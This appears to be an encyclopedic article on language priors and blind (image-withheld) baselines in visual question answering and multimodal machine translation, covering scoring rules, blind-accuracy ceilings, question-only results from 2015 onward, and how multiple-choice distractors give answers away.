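# Language priors and blind baselines in visual question answering and multimodal machine translation

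## What it means to test a vision task without the image

In visual question answering (VQA), a system answers a natural-language question about an image. In multimodal machine translation, it translates a sentence, usually an image caption, with the image as an extra input. Both tasks became standard tests of how well a system combines language with vision, but in both, a system that never receives the image often scores nearly as well as one that does, and sometimes just as well. Researchers measure how much a system can do without the image by running the task "blind", with the image withheld. There are several ways to do this, and they measure different things.

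### The two tasks

A visual question answering (VQA) system receives an image and a question about it, such as a photograph of a fruit bowl and "What colour is the banana?", and has to return a short answer, such as "yellow". *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) set up the task in this form, with free-form questions and answers. Its 204,721 photographs came from an existing collection, MS COCO, and crowd workers wrote three questions about each. The workers were asked to write questions that any human could easily answer while looking at the picture but that would stump a "smart robot", and to avoid questions that need no picture. The paper gives the banana question as an example of one that a system can answer without looking at the image.

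In translation, a French translator might be given the sentence "He is holding a bat" and a picture of the man. The right word is *batte* if he is playing baseball and *chauve-souris* if he has caught the animal, and only the picture shows which. *Tackling Ambiguity with Images* (Futeral, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) gives similar cases, including "We'll have to get rid of that mole", where the mole may be a mark on the skin or an animal in the lawn. The usual form of the task comes from the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose *Shared Task* (2018) asked for German, French or Czech versions of English sentences describing an image, given the sentence and the image. That definition does not require the sentence to be ambiguous, and a competent translator can translate a caption such as "Two dogs play with an orange toy in tall grass" without the image.

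### Scoring

People word their answers differently and sometimes disagree, so Agrawal and colleagues collected ten answers to every question, each from a different person. An answer *a* then earns

accuracy(*a*) = min(number of annotators who gave *a* / 3, 1).

*The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a question about how someone has cut some vegetables. Four annotators wrote "diced", two wrote "cubed" and one wrote "with knife". A system that outputs "diced" gets min(4/3, 1) = 1, the full score. "Cubed" gets 2/3, "with knife" gets 1/3, and an answer that no annotator gave gets 0.

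Published scores do not quite follow the formula because the official software leaves out each annotator in turn, applies the formula to the remaining nine, and averages the ten results. For "cubed", eight of the ten groups contain both votes (2/3 each) and two contain only one (1/3 each), so the average is 60% instead of 67%. One vote is worth 30%, three are worth 90%, and four or more give the full 100%. The software also puts everything in lower case, drops articles and turns number words into digits before matching, according to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, but it does not recognise synonyms.

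Jolly and colleagues point out that an answer can earn full marks without being the most common one. If annotators split six to four on a yes/no question, "yes" and "no" both score 100%, so a system without the image can earn full marks by guessing either one.

Many later benchmarks use multiple-choice questions with a single correct option, and the score is the share of questions answered correctly. The chance level, the expected score from random guessing, is then 1/*k* for a question with *k* options.

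Translation has no short list of right answers, so automatic scores compare the output with a human reference translation. BLEU counts the words and short word sequences they share, and penalises output that is too short. METEOR matches individual words, can give credit for shared stems and synonyms, and takes account of word order. COMET is a neural network trained to predict human quality ratings from the source sentence, the output and the reference. *Findings of the Second Shared Task on Multimodal Machine Translation* (Elliott, Barrault and colleagues, 2017) used METEOR as the main measure for ranking systems. If a system writes *chauve-souris* where the picture calls for *batte*, BLEU and METEOR count one wrong word among several right ones, even if the sentence becomes absurd.

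### Blind baselines, language priors and shortcuts

A *blind baseline* is a system scored on a vision task without access to the image. The 2017 translation contest used a text-only neural translation system as its official baseline, and the entries that used images had to beat it.

A blind baseline can do well because of the *language prior*, which is what the wording of a question or sentence alone reveals about the correct output. "What colour is the banana?" strongly suggests the answer "yellow". "He is holding a bat" is less helpful to a translation system that must decide whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment, but adding "and waiting for the pitch" makes the sporting sense clear.

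A *unimodal shortcut* is a pattern in one input, text or image, that yields the correct output without the other input. Most of the research concerns shortcuts in the text, but images can contain them too. For example, a photograph of a tennis match suggests the answer "tennis" even without a question. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) introduces a Polish benchmark for vision-language models, which are large language models that also accept images. It tests for both kinds of shortcut. One run removes the image, and another removes the question, leaving the model only the image and any answer options.

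*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides text-based shortcuts by their source. Some come from general knowledge. For example, a language model can estimate the height of a refrigerator in a video because refrigerators are all about the same height. Others come from patterns in a particular benchmark. In VSI-Bench, a set of questions about the layout of filmed rooms, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". A model cannot know this from general knowledge and has to learn it from examples, so how a researcher withholds the image affects which shortcuts the test reveals.

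### Three ways to withhold the image

**Training a model without images.** The researcher removes the images from a training set, trains a model on the remaining text and scores it on new items. This measures how well text alone predicts the correct output once a model has trained on similar examples. Agrawal and colleagues trained question-only models in 2015, and these did better than they had expected. More recently, in *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays.

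Brown and colleagues apply the method to the test set itself. They split it into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers of four parts, score it on the fifth, and rotate until they have scored every question. They treat the result as a lower bound, because a stronger learner might find patterns theirs missed.

Their comparison of two benchmarks shows what the training adds. Before any training, the language model Qwen2-7B put an average probability of 25.5% on the correct option in VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2% in MMStar, a benchmark whose makers had picked questions that need the image. Chance on MMStar is 25%, so both benchmarks seemed about equally hard to answer without the image. After training on the text, the averages rose to 39.1% on VSI-Bench and 29.5% on MMStar. VSI-Bench contained many patterns that the model could use only after training.

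**Removing the image from a trained model at test time.** The model is trained with images, and the researcher removes them only for the test. This measures how much the model's score depends on the image. The score with the image minus the score without it is the *vision gap*. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* removes only the image and keeps the prompt and scoring rules the same.

A vision-language model's score without the image is hard to interpret, because its training may not have prepared it for a missing image. One cannot assume that it will behave like the language model it was built from. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) compared the two directly. On identical text, the confidence of Qwen2.5-VL-7B matched its accuracy less well than did that of Qwen2.5-7B, its text-only relative, and the open model LLaVA showed the same kind of failure. A low score may therefore mean that the missing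 image disrupted the model, even where the text would have been enough.

A blind score also depends on the wording of the prompt. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 questions from three benchmarks without their images, once with no comment and once with a note that the image was missing and an instruction to guess. On all three benchmarks, accuracy was lower with the second prompt. Both results are blind scores for the same model on the same questions, so a reader who sees only one could easily mistake it for the only blind score.

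Some models leave questions unanswered. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 79% of questions without an image and 38% with one. Suppose a model answers 20 questions out of 100 and gets 12 right. Its blind accuracy is 12% if unanswered questions count as errors and 60% if the researcher excludes them. Either method is acceptable, but scores from one are not comparable with scores from the other.

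**Substituting an incongruent image.** An *incongruent image* is an unrelated image put in place of the correct one. The model receives the kind of input it trained on, with the wrong content, and the experiment asks whether its output depends on *which* image it gets. Elliott (2018), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Translation*, turned this into a measure. Let *x* be the source sentence, *y* the reference translation, *v* the correct image and *v′* an incongruent one, and let *E* be any quality score. Over *N* sentences,

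image awareness = (1/*N*) Σ [*E*(*x*, *y*, *v*) − *E*(*x*, *y*, *v′*)].

For *E*, Elliott used either METEOR or the probability that the model assigns to the reference translation. He obtained the incongruent images by shuffling the images among the captions five times. A positive average means that the model does better with the right image than with a random one.

Replacing an image with a wrong one can mislead the model, whereas removing the image only takes away information. *Increasing Visual Awareness in Multimodal Neural Machine Translation* (2022) uses the term "incongruent decoding" for both a random replacement image and image features set to zero. A model asked about the colour of the banana with no image may say "yellow" from the language prior and be right. If it is shown a red fruit bowl with no banana in it, it may say "red" instead. The swap then lowers the score even though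 the model could answer without the picture, so a drop after a swap does not measure how many questions need the picture.

### The best score a blind system could reach

For a given set of questions there is a ceiling on blind accuracy, and it is easy to derive. Write *p*(*a*|*q*) for the share of cases in which *a* is the correct answer when the question is *q*. A blind system cannot tell one image from another, so it has nothing to go on but *q*. The best it can do is to give the most common answer every time, which is right in a share max_a *p*(*a*|*q*) of cases. Averaging over questions, with *p*(*q*) for how often each occurs, gives

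best blind accuracy = Σ_q *p*(*q*) · max_a *p*(*a*|*q*).

Suppose a test has 100 items. Of these, 60 are the question "What colour is the banana?", and the answer is "yellow" in 80% of them, "green" in 15% and "brown" in 5%. The other 40 are the question "Is the man holding a bat?", with 55% "yes" and 45% "no". A blind system should always answer "yellow" to the first question and "yes" to the second, which gives an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.70. No blind system can have an expected accuracy above 70% on questions drawn in these proportions. Varying the answers to match the real proportions, with "green" 15% of the time and so on, would lower the average accuracy to about 60%.

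Agrawal and colleagues used a rough version of this rule as a baseline, sorting questions into types by their opening words and giving the most popular answer for each type. A system that reads the whole question can do better. Suppose half of all "what colour" questions concern bananas, 80% of them yellow and the rest green, and half concern fire engines, 90% of them red. A system that reads only "what colour" can get at most 45% right, by always answering "red", but if it also reads the noun it can answer "yellow" for bananas and "red" for fire engines and get 85% right.

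The formula needs two adjustments to fit real benchmarks. Under the VQA scoring rule, answers can earn partial credit, so the average credit for *a* replaces *p*(*a*|*q*). In multiple choice, *q* must include the options, since a blind system also reads them. If every question in a test set is worded differently, the most common answer to each is trivially correct, and the formula gives a useless 100%. The shares must therefore be calculated over all the images about which people might have asked a given question. Nobody knows those shares exactly, so researchers estimate the ceiling from below by training blind models and measuring their scores.

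The formula contains no model, so whether the text predicts the answer depends only on the data. Whether a system ignores the image is a separate question about the model, and two networks given the same test can differ. Researchers considered both explanations when multimodal translation systems translated about as well with unrelated pictures as with the correct ones. *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation* (2019) noted that such results seemed to point to limitations in the models, while Elliott suspected that the data were at least partly responsible. Most of this work used Multi30K, a dataset of translated captions that did not necessarily require a system to use the pictures, and the people who wrote its German translations had never seen them.

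## The 2015 results for borrowed captions and question-only models

In 2015 several groups working on images and language compared their elaborate systems with very simple ones, and the simple ones came surprisingly close in performance. One such result came from image captioning, in which a system describes a photograph in a sentence. The simple captioning system used the photograph, so it was not a blind baseline, but it revealed how much repetition there was in MS COCO, the photo collection from which the VQA dataset took its images.

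### Captions borrowed from similar photographs

Most captioning systems of the time composed a new sentence for each photograph. Devlin, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Language Models for Image Captioning*, compared systems of this kind with one that composed nothing and copied a caption from its training data. It had plenty to copy from, since the 82,783 training photographs came with five human captions each. Devlin, Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning*, describe the copying method in detail:

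1. An image-recognition network turns every photograph into a long list of numbers. The system compares the new photograph's list with those of the training photographs and finds the *k* most similar ones.
2. It pools the captions of those *k* photographs into a set *C* of 5*k* candidates.
3. It picks the candidate that most resembles the rest of the pool.

In symbols, the chosen caption is

*c*\* = argmax_{*c* ∈ *C*} Σ_{*c′* ∈ *C*} Sim(*c*, *c′*),

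where Sim measures how many words and short word sequences two captions share. Some of the *k* photographs are poor matches, and their captions distort the sum. The final version therefore compares each candidate only with the *m* captions closest to it:

*c*\* = argmax_{*c* ∈ *C*} max_{*M* ⊂ *C*, |*M*| = *m*} Σ_{*c′* ∈ *M*} Sim(*c*, *c′*).

With the best settings for BLEU, *k* = 90 and *m* = 125, the system chooses among 450 captions and picks one near the middle of a large cluster. This is usually a safe sentence, such as "A man riding a wave on a surfboard", that fits many similar photographs. Devlin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between risk and reward. "A red car" is a better caption than "a car" if the car is red but a much worse one if it is blue, so a mixed pool of neighbours favours the vaguer wording. The pooling is essential, since a random caption from the single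 most similar photograph scored only 11.2 BLEU.

The table compares the copying system with two that compose captions. The recurrent network generates a sentence word by word from the image features. The word-detection system predicts which words belong in the caption, arranges them into candidate sentences, and chooses the one that best fits the image with the help of another network. For the human judgements, people saw a photograph with one system caption and one human caption, without knowing which was which, and said which was better.

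| System | BLEU | At least as good as the human caption | BLEU on the fifth of images least like the training set | BLEU on the fifth most like it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from similar images | 26.0 | 27.6% | 18.4 | 33.2 |
| Recurrent network | 25.7 | 29.0% | 18.8 | 32.0 |
| Word detection | 25.7 | 34.0% | 20.9 | 29.9 |

The copying system had the highest BLEU score of the three and the lowest human rating. Its BLEU score also depended heavily on how closely the image resembled the training set. It was 2.5 points behind the word-detection system on the least similar photographs and 3.3 points ahead on the most similar. The recurrent network composed its own captions but showed almost the same pattern, probably because 60.3% of them appeared word for word in the training data, compared with 4.8% of captions written by people.

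On the official COCO test server, a version of the copying system scored 27.9 BLEU, while captions written by people scored 21.7. BLEU is therefore a poor guide to which system describes a picture better.

The copying system needs the photograph to find its neighbours, so its success doesn't show that captioning can be done blind. When Devlin and colleagues replaced the network's image features with an older, cruder kind based on contours and textures, BLEU fell to 9.0. The copying system's results do show that many COCO photographs are similar enough to share a caption, and that captions generic enough to be shared can score well on the automatic metric. Devlin and colleagues attribute part of the repetition to COCO's makers choosing each image to fit one of 80 object categories.

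### Question-only models on DAQUAR and COCO-QA

For question answering, researchers could remove the image altogether. The first major dataset for the task, DAQUAR, has 12,468 question-answer pairs about photographs of indoor scenes. In *Ask Your Neurons*, Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2015) trained a network that read the question one word at a time, along with image features, and then produced an answer. They also trained a version that received only the question. The best version with images answered 19.43% of the test questions correctly, and the best question-only version answered 17.15%.

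They then asked people to answer the questions without the photographs. People got 7.34% right according to the results table, or 7.86% according to the running text. By either figure, the blind network was right more than twice as often as people who couldn't see the photographs. With the photographs, people got 50.20% right.

On a reduced version of DAQUAR with 37 object categories, one blind network scored higher than its counterpart with images, 32.32% to 29.27%. But the reduced test set has only 297 questions, so the difference is about nine answers, and for networks trained to give one-word answers, adding the image raised accuracy from 31.65% to 34.68%.

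Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2016), in a longer version of *Ask Your Neurons*, tested some rules that involve no understanding, and the results help explain how a network could guess better than people. Answering "2" to every question scored 4.97% on the full dataset. Giving the most common answer for each of a few question types, such as colour or counting questions, scored 11.35%. A look-up table stored the most common training answer to each exact question, ignoring words such as "the", and returned nothing if the question was new. It scored 15.44%, which was twice as high as people without images and within two points of the blind network. The table contains no common sense, but it was built from the training answers, which the people had not seen.

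Some of the blind network's guesses were common sense, such as that cabinets are brown or that there is a chair in front of the table. Others make sense only as answers memorized from the dataset. The network answered "11" when asked how many bottles were on a desk. It answered "6" when asked how many burner knobs there were, because the same question had appeared in training with that answer, about a different photograph.

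Ren, Kiros and Zemel (2015) were unhappy that a system could do well on DAQUAR by giving the most common answers. In *Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering*, they tried to make guessing harder with a larger dataset, COCO-QA, built by automatically turning COCO captions into questions. For example, "A man is riding a horse" becomes "What is the man riding?", with the answer "horse". Their program discarded very rare answers and became less likely to keep a question the more often its answer had already appeared. This reduced the share of the most common answer words in the test set from 24.98% to 7.30%.

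It worked against the crudest guessing, as a baseline that gave the most common answer for each of the four question types (object, number, colour and location) scored just 7.30%. But a model that read the whole question without seeing the image scored 37.52%. Even when answers are spread fairly evenly across a dataset, a question such as "What is the man riding?" can still have only a few likely answers. In addition, 18.70% of the question-answer pairs in the COCO-QA test set overlapped with pairs in the training set.

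The image mattered on COCO-QA, where a combination of three models that used both the image and the question reached 57.84%, about 20 points above the best blind model. A model given the image and only the type of question scored 43.02%, also more than any blind model. On the reduced DAQUAR set, the same combination was only about four points ahead of the blind models (36.94% against 32.73%).

Ren and colleagues give three possible reasons why the image helped more on COCO-QA than on DAQUAR. Their image network had been trained on ImageNet, whose labelled photographs resemble COCO's more than DAQUAR's furnished rooms. COCO photographs also contain fewer objects and less clutter, and COCO-QA has more training data. All three reasons concern how well a model can use an image rather than how easily it can guess the answer from the question. The blind models also scored higher on COCO-QA than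 on DAQUAR. The small gain from adding images on DAQUAR was therefore weak evidence that its questions could be answered without them.

### The baselines on the VQA dataset

The VQA dataset was much larger than either of these, and the people who wrote its questions had been told to make the image necessary. Agrawal and colleagues nevertheless found that a network could answer about half of the questions without the image. In their conference paper, a question-only network scored 48.76% and the same design with the image scored 53.74%. They also noted that the type of question was informative about the answer. A later version of the paper added a deeper network for reading questions and raised the scores to 50.39% and 57.75%. The table gives these later results for free-form answers.

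| System | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.66 | 70.81 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| Most common answer for the question type | 37.54 | 71.03 | 35.77 | 9.38 |
| Image-only network | 28.13 | 64.01 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| Question-only network | 50.39 | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 |
| Network with question and image | 57.75 | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 |
| People without the image | 40.81 | 67.60 | 25.77 | 21.22 |
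| People with the image | 83.30 | 95.77 | 83.39 | 72.67 |

The human and network scores come from different parts of the test data, so differences of a point or so between them mean little.

The image-only network did worse than always answering "yes". This is expected, because a picture of a kitchen without the question doesn't indicate whether the answer should be a colour, a number or "yes". The question narrows a thousand possible answers to a handful, and the image is needed to choose among them.

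### Why "yes" scores 71% when 59% of the answers are "yes"

Of the individual answers that people gave to yes/no questions, 58.83% were "yes", but a system that always answers "yes" scores 70.81% on those questions. The extra 12 points come from the scoring rule, which gives credit for agreeing with a minority of the ten annotators.

Kafle and Kanan (2016), in *Visual Question Answering*, a survey of the field, found that "yes" was the majority answer to 58% of the yes/no questions in the training and validation data. A model that always answers "yes" gets full marks on these questions, which gives it 58 points out of 100. To reach 71, it must earn the other 13 points from the remaining 42% of questions, whose majority answer is "no", by scoring an average of about 30% on them. Under the official scoring method, an answer given by one of the ten annotators earns 30%, so an average of about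 one "yes" vote per "no" question is enough to produce the inflated score.

In practice, the dissent is less evenly spread. Kafle and Kanan found that on more than 13% of the yes/no questions, "yes" and "no" each had more than three votes, so both answers earned full marks. One such question, about a picture of an aircraft, was "Would you like to fly in that?" Four annotators said yes and six said no.

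The same leniency inflates the yes/no score of every system in the table. The useful part of the scale runs from about 71%, for a system that always gives the same answer, to about 96%, for people looking at the picture. The question-only network scored 7.6 points higher than the constant guesser, and adding the image raised the score by another 2.1 points.

### Where the image helped

The image raised the network's overall score by 7.36 points, but most of the gain came from one kind of question. It was worth 2.09 points on yes/no questions, 2.09 on number questions and 13.05 on everything else. In the training data, yes/no questions make up 38.37% of the total, number questions 12.31% and the rest 49.32%. Weighting the gains by these shares gives

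0.3837 × 2.09 + 0.1231 × 2.09 + 0.4932 × 13.05 ≈ 0.8 + 0.3 + 6.4 = 7.5 points,

close to the measured total. About six-sevenths of the image's contribution came from the half of the questions that ask for something other than a number or a yes or no.

A finer breakdown by the questions' opening words gives a sense of what the network gained from the images. Agrawal and colleagues produced it with a simpler model that ignores word order. Adding the image raised this model's accuracy on "What sport…" questions from 37.96% to 81.12%, and on "What animal…" questions from 23.12% to 59.70%. Accuracy fell from 43.78% to 40.33% on "How many…" questions and from 70.76% to 69.87% on "Is the…" questions. The image features described the scene as a whole, so they helped the model recognise a tennis match but not count the players or check whether one of them was wearing a hat. The gains had little effect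 on the overall score because "What sport" and "What animal" questions together make up less than 1.5% of the dataset, while "How many" and "Is the" questions each make up about 10%.

The models were generally weak at counting. On number questions, the full VQA network scored only one point higher than a rule that gives the most common answer for each question type. Ren and colleagues found much the same on COCO-QA, where adding the image raised scores by more than 20 points on questions about objects but by only about two on number questions.

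The human scores indicate how much the image could have contributed. On yes/no questions, people with the image scored 17 points higher than the question-only network, and giving the network the image closed two points of that gap. It closed two of 49 points on number questions and 13 of 43 on the others. People found the information in the photographs, but the network mostly failed to extract it.

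### Did the blind network have common sense?

People who could not see the image correctly answered only about 21% of the questions whose answers were not yes, no or a number. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that understanding visual information was critical to VQA and that common sense alone was not enough.

People's accuracy roughly doubled, from 40.81% to 83.30%, when they could see the picture. Some of their blind guesses were sensible but wrong. Asked "What is on the bookshelf?", three people without the photograph all said "books", while those who saw it said "nothing". Asked the colour of a hydrant that was white and orange, two people without the photograph guessed red and one guessed yellow.

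But people's scores without the image are a poor guide to how well a network can do without it. The question-only network scored 50.39%, almost ten points more than people did. A small network from 2015 is unlikely to have had more knowledge of the world than they had, but it had trained on almost 370,000 questions with their answers, which the people had not seen.

The breakdown by answer type supports this explanation. On yes/no questions, people without the image scored 67.60%, lower than always answering "yes" would have scored. On number questions they scored 25.77%, ten points below the rule that gives the most common answer for the question type. They had no way of knowing that "2" accounts for 26.04% of the answers to number questions, or that "yes" is more likely to be correct when someone has written the question while looking at the picture. Agrawal and colleagues noticed that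 the spread of colours, numbers and even yes/no answers changed markedly when people could not see the image. They also suspected that the question-only models were exploiting "subtle statistical priors" in the questions. The look-up table on DAQUAR is further evidence, since it used only stored answers and still beat people who could not see the image.

On the remaining questions, people without the image scored 21.22%, more than twice the 9.38% scored by the question-type rule, so ordinary knowledge of the world helped. The blind network scored 30.03%, so it must have used more than the opening words, and some of what it learned from the rest of the question probably counts as knowledge. Kafle and Kanan found 73 questions in the dataset that asked "What color are the trees?", and for 70 of them the majority answer was "green". A network can learn from such answer counts that trees are green,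 which people already know. In a case like this, common sense and dataset statistics lead to the same guess, so a blind score can't be used to distinguish them.

The human study supports a narrower claim than the one Agrawal and colleagues made. It shows that people need the image to answer these questions well, but not that a high VQA score requires vision, because a trained system scored 50.39 from the text alone, compared with 57.75 for the full network.

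Later systems soon made better use of the images, while question-only accuracy stopped rising, at least for models of that generation. Malinowski and colleagues tried four kinds of question-only network on VQA in their 2016 paper, and all of them scored between about 47% and 49% on the validation set. Kafle and Kanan's survey lists a question-only score of 49.56% on the test data. The best system in the survey that used the image and no additional training data reached 65.07%, roughly 15 points higher and twice the advantage that the image had given in 2015. The gap in the original results was small partly because the first networks could extract so little from an image.

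## Simple models and answer options that give the answer away

Like blind networks, some other simple systems came close to elaborate ones. *Simple Baseline for Visual Question Answering* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, December 2015) presented a model that receives the image but treats the question as an unordered collection of words. It scored about as well as most of the networks published by then. Later work on multiple-choice questions found that a model could do well with even less, because the wrong options were often recognisable as wrong.

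### A bag of words joined to an image vector

The model works in three steps:

1. It turns the question into a list of numbers (a vector) that records which words occur but not their order. This is known as a "bag of words".
2. GoogLeNet, an existing image-recognition network, turns the photograph into a second vector.
3. The model joins the two vectors end to end, and a single layer computes a score for each of 5,216 possible answers. A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the most probable answer wins.

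The model's code is about ten lines long, and training took ten hours on one graphics card. The model scored 55.72% on the VQA dataset's free-form questions, the same as a recurrent network that draws on outside knowledge. The recurrent network in the original VQA paper had scored 53.74%, and a system that assembles a different network for each question had scored 54.80%. Only one system in the comparison scored higher than the model, at 57.22%.

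Agrawal and colleagues had already scored 52.64% with a bag of words and image features, less than with their recurrent network. Zhou and colleagues scored three points higher with the same basic design, partly by tuning the learning rates of its two layers separately. This gain was larger than the difference between most competing designs.

Zhou and colleagues compared the bag of words with only one attention model, a type of model that gives more weight to the parts of the image that seem relevant to the question. They left out three other attention papers because those had used an earlier release of the dataset or their own division of it. The attention model they included scored 60.96% on VQA's multiple-choice questions, against 61.68% for the bag of words. Stacked attention networks, one of the omitted designs, later scored 58.7% on the standard free-form test, three points more than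 the bag of words.

### What the word weights revealed

Because the model has only one layer after the two vectors, the score of each answer splits exactly into a part from the words and a part from the image:

*r* = *M*_w *x*_w + *M*_v *x*_v,

where *x*_w and *x*_v are the word and image vectors and *M*_w and *M*_v are the learned weights. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a baseball photograph with the question "what are they doing". On the words alone, the top answers were "playing wii" (10.62), "eating" (9.97) and "playing frisbee" (9.24). The full model correctly answered "playing baseball", with a score of 10.67, of which 8.66 came from the words and 2.01 from the image.

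They concluded that the question words usually dominate the prediction. But the size of each part of the score is a poor measure of its influence, which depends on how much that part varies from one answer to the next. If the words added another ten points to every answer, their share of the score would rise without changing any prediction. In the baseball example, the image supplied less than a fifth of the winning score but still changed the answer.

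Sometimes the words did outweigh the image. For another photograph, the image part of the model gave high scores to "baseball", "batting" and "glove". Asked "what are people doing", the model still answered "flying kites", because the words scored that answer 2.02 points higher than "playing baseball", while the image scored "playing baseball" only 1.54 points higher.

The model is also severely limited because the image part of its formula doesn't depend on the question. The photograph adds the same amount to the score for "red" whether the question is about the hat or the car. More elaborate networks could combine the image and the question in ways this model could not, yet most of those in the comparison scored no higher. Either they had not learned to use that ability well, or it seldom helped on the test.

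### The same architecture, trained better

By 2017 the best systems had moved well past the bag of words, and it was natural to credit their increasingly complex attention mechanisms. Kazemi and Elqursh (2017), in *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer*, reached 64.6% on VQA v1 with a fairly plain one, against 64.2% for the best previous result. A recurrent network summarises the question as a vector *s*. An image network divides the photograph into a 14 × 14 grid and describes each cell *l* with features *φ_l*. The model then gives each cell a weight and takes the weighted average:

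*α_l* ∝ exp *F*(*s*, *φ_l*),  *x* = Σ_l *α_l φ_l*,

where *F* is a small learned network and the weights add up to 1. The model does this twice, with different weights, and passes both averages and the question vector to a classifier that chooses among 3,000 answers.

This is almost the same architecture as stacked attention networks, which had scored 58.9%. The difference of nearly six points came from a newer image network and from details of training. Kazemi and Elqursh tested some of these details by changing one at a time and measuring accuracy on the validation set:

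| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 60.95 |
| Without attention | 57.72 |
| Without dropout (randomly switching off inputs in training) in the attention and classifier layers | 56.98 |
| Without rescaling the image features to a standard length | 54.69 |

Removing attention lowered accuracy by about three points. Removing the rescaling lowered it by about twice as much, though accuracy without rescaling was still rising slowly when training stopped. Comparisons between published systems had often mixed the gain from a component like attention with the effects of better image features and more careful training, so they overstated how much new architectures had contributed.

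### Scoring each option as right or wrong

In *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016) asked whether systems designed to "reason" about images did better than a model that could simply exploit patterns in the data. They worked mainly with *Visual7W* (Zhu, Groth and colleagues, 2015), a dataset of questions about COCO photographs. Each question has four options, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

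Most systems treated the possible answers as outputs to choose from. Jabri and colleagues made the answer an input. Their network takes an image, a question and one candidate answer, and estimates the probability that the three belong together:

*y* = σ(*W*₂ max(0, *W*₁*x*) + *b*),

where *x* is the image, question and answer vectors joined end to end, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The question and answer vectors are just averages of word vectors. The network scores each of the four options separately and picks the highest. To see what each input contributed, they trained further versions without the image, without the question, or without either.

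| System | Inputs | Accuracy on Visual7W |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | none | 25.0 |
| Right-or-wrong network | options | 52.9 |
| Right-or-wrong network | question, options | 58.5 |
| Right-or-wrong network | image, options | 63.8 |
| Right-or-wrong network | image, question, options | 67.1 |
| Recurrent network | image, question, options | 52.1 |
| Recurrent network with attention | image, question, options | 55.6 |
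| Bilinear pooling with attention | image, question, options | 62.2 |

A network given neither the photograph nor the question answered correctly more than half the time, slightly more often than a recurrent network given both. When it was also given the question, still without the photograph, it outperformed the recurrent network with attention.

The comparison was somewhat uneven. Zhu and colleagues trained their recurrent networks only on correct answers, while Jabri and colleagues also trained their network on wrong options, so it could learn what those tended to look like. When Jabri and colleagues made their network choose among the 5,000 most common answers instead, its accuracy fell from 67.1% to 52.2%. They attribute the original version's advantage to recognising that answers such as "two people" and "two persons" are alike, but training on the wrong options probably helped too.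 On VQA, where most wrong options came from a shared pool, the advantage was only about four points.

Jabri and colleagues concluded that the systems of the time did not perform significantly better than ones designed to exploit dataset biases. They suggested that this might be because the best systems were the ones that exploited the biases best, or because all the early systems were so poorly suited to the task that they reached the same limit in performance.

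Under either explanation, the models still used the image. Adding it raised accuracy from 58.5% to 67.1% overall, and from 63% to 77% on questions about what someone was doing. The gain was only about one percentage point on counting questions and about four on "why" questions. For one "why" question, about why the ground is white, the options are "snow", "sand", "stones" and "concrete", so a model hardly needs the picture to answer it.

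A transfer experiment gives better evidence that the image mattered. Jabri and colleagues trained the network on VQA and tested it on Visual7W, so it could not learn the habits of the people who wrote Visual7W's options. With the image and options but no question, it scored 29.4%, which is close to chance. It had scored 63.8% with the same inputs when trained on Visual7W, although both datasets use COCO photographs. After training on VQA, it scored 41.1% with the question and options, and 53.8% with all three inputs. Adding the image therefore raised accuracy by almost 13 points, compared with fewer than nine when the network had trained on Visual7W.

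### How distractors reveal the correct answer

Crowd workers wrote three plausible distractors (wrong options) for each Visual7W question. They knew the correct answer but couldn't see the photograph. *Being Negative but Constructively* (Chao, Hu and Sha, 2017) identified two ways this gave the answer away.

The first clue is in the wording of the options alone. People who invent wrong answers use phrases in different proportions from people who describe what is in a picture. The training set has 69,817 questions with 19,503 different correct answers. If the roughly 210,000 distractors had been drawn evenly from those answers, each would have appeared as a distractor about 10.7 times, but the actual average was 7.2.

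Chao and colleagues turned this imbalance into a rule that needs no neural network. For an option *C* that appears in the training data *t* times as a correct answer and *d* times as a distractor, with *K* = 3 distractors per question,

*P*(correct | *C*) = *t* / (*t* + *d*/*K*).

Suppose "a train" was correct 12 times in training and a distractor nine times. Its score is 12 / (12 + 3) = 0.8. A phrase that was only a distractor scores 0, and one that never appears in training scores 0.5. Picking the highest-scoring option gave 48.73% accuracy on the test set, only about four points less than the network given just the options.

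The options can also give the answer away when combined with the image. For "What animal is running?", the options "dog", "tiger", "lion" and "cat" are all plausible, but if a dog is the only animal in the picture, a system that can recognise a dog doesn't need the question. People who saw the picture and options but not the question chose correctly 75.3% of the time. Given the question and options but no picture, people scored only 36.4%, well below the network, because they had not studied the distractors in the training set.

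### Rebuilding the options

Chao and colleagues automatically replaced the distractors with phrases that were correct answers elsewhere in the dataset, which makes a distractor much harder to spot from its wording. For each question, they took three distractors from the answers to similar questions about other images, so that the question alone would not be enough to identify the correct answer. They took another three from the answers to other questions about the same image, so that recognising something in the picture would not be enough either. They removed candidates too close in meaning to the correct answer, then retrained and tested the models on the new options.

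| Inputs | Original distractors | From the same image only | From similar questions only | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 14.3 |
| Options | 52.9 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 17.7 |
| Image, options | 62.4 | 27.3 | 55.0 | 23.6 |
| Question, options | 58.2 | 84.1 | 40.7 | 37.8 |
| Image, question, options | 65.7 | 84.1 | 57.6 | 52.0 |
| People with all three | 88.4 | – | – | 84.1 |

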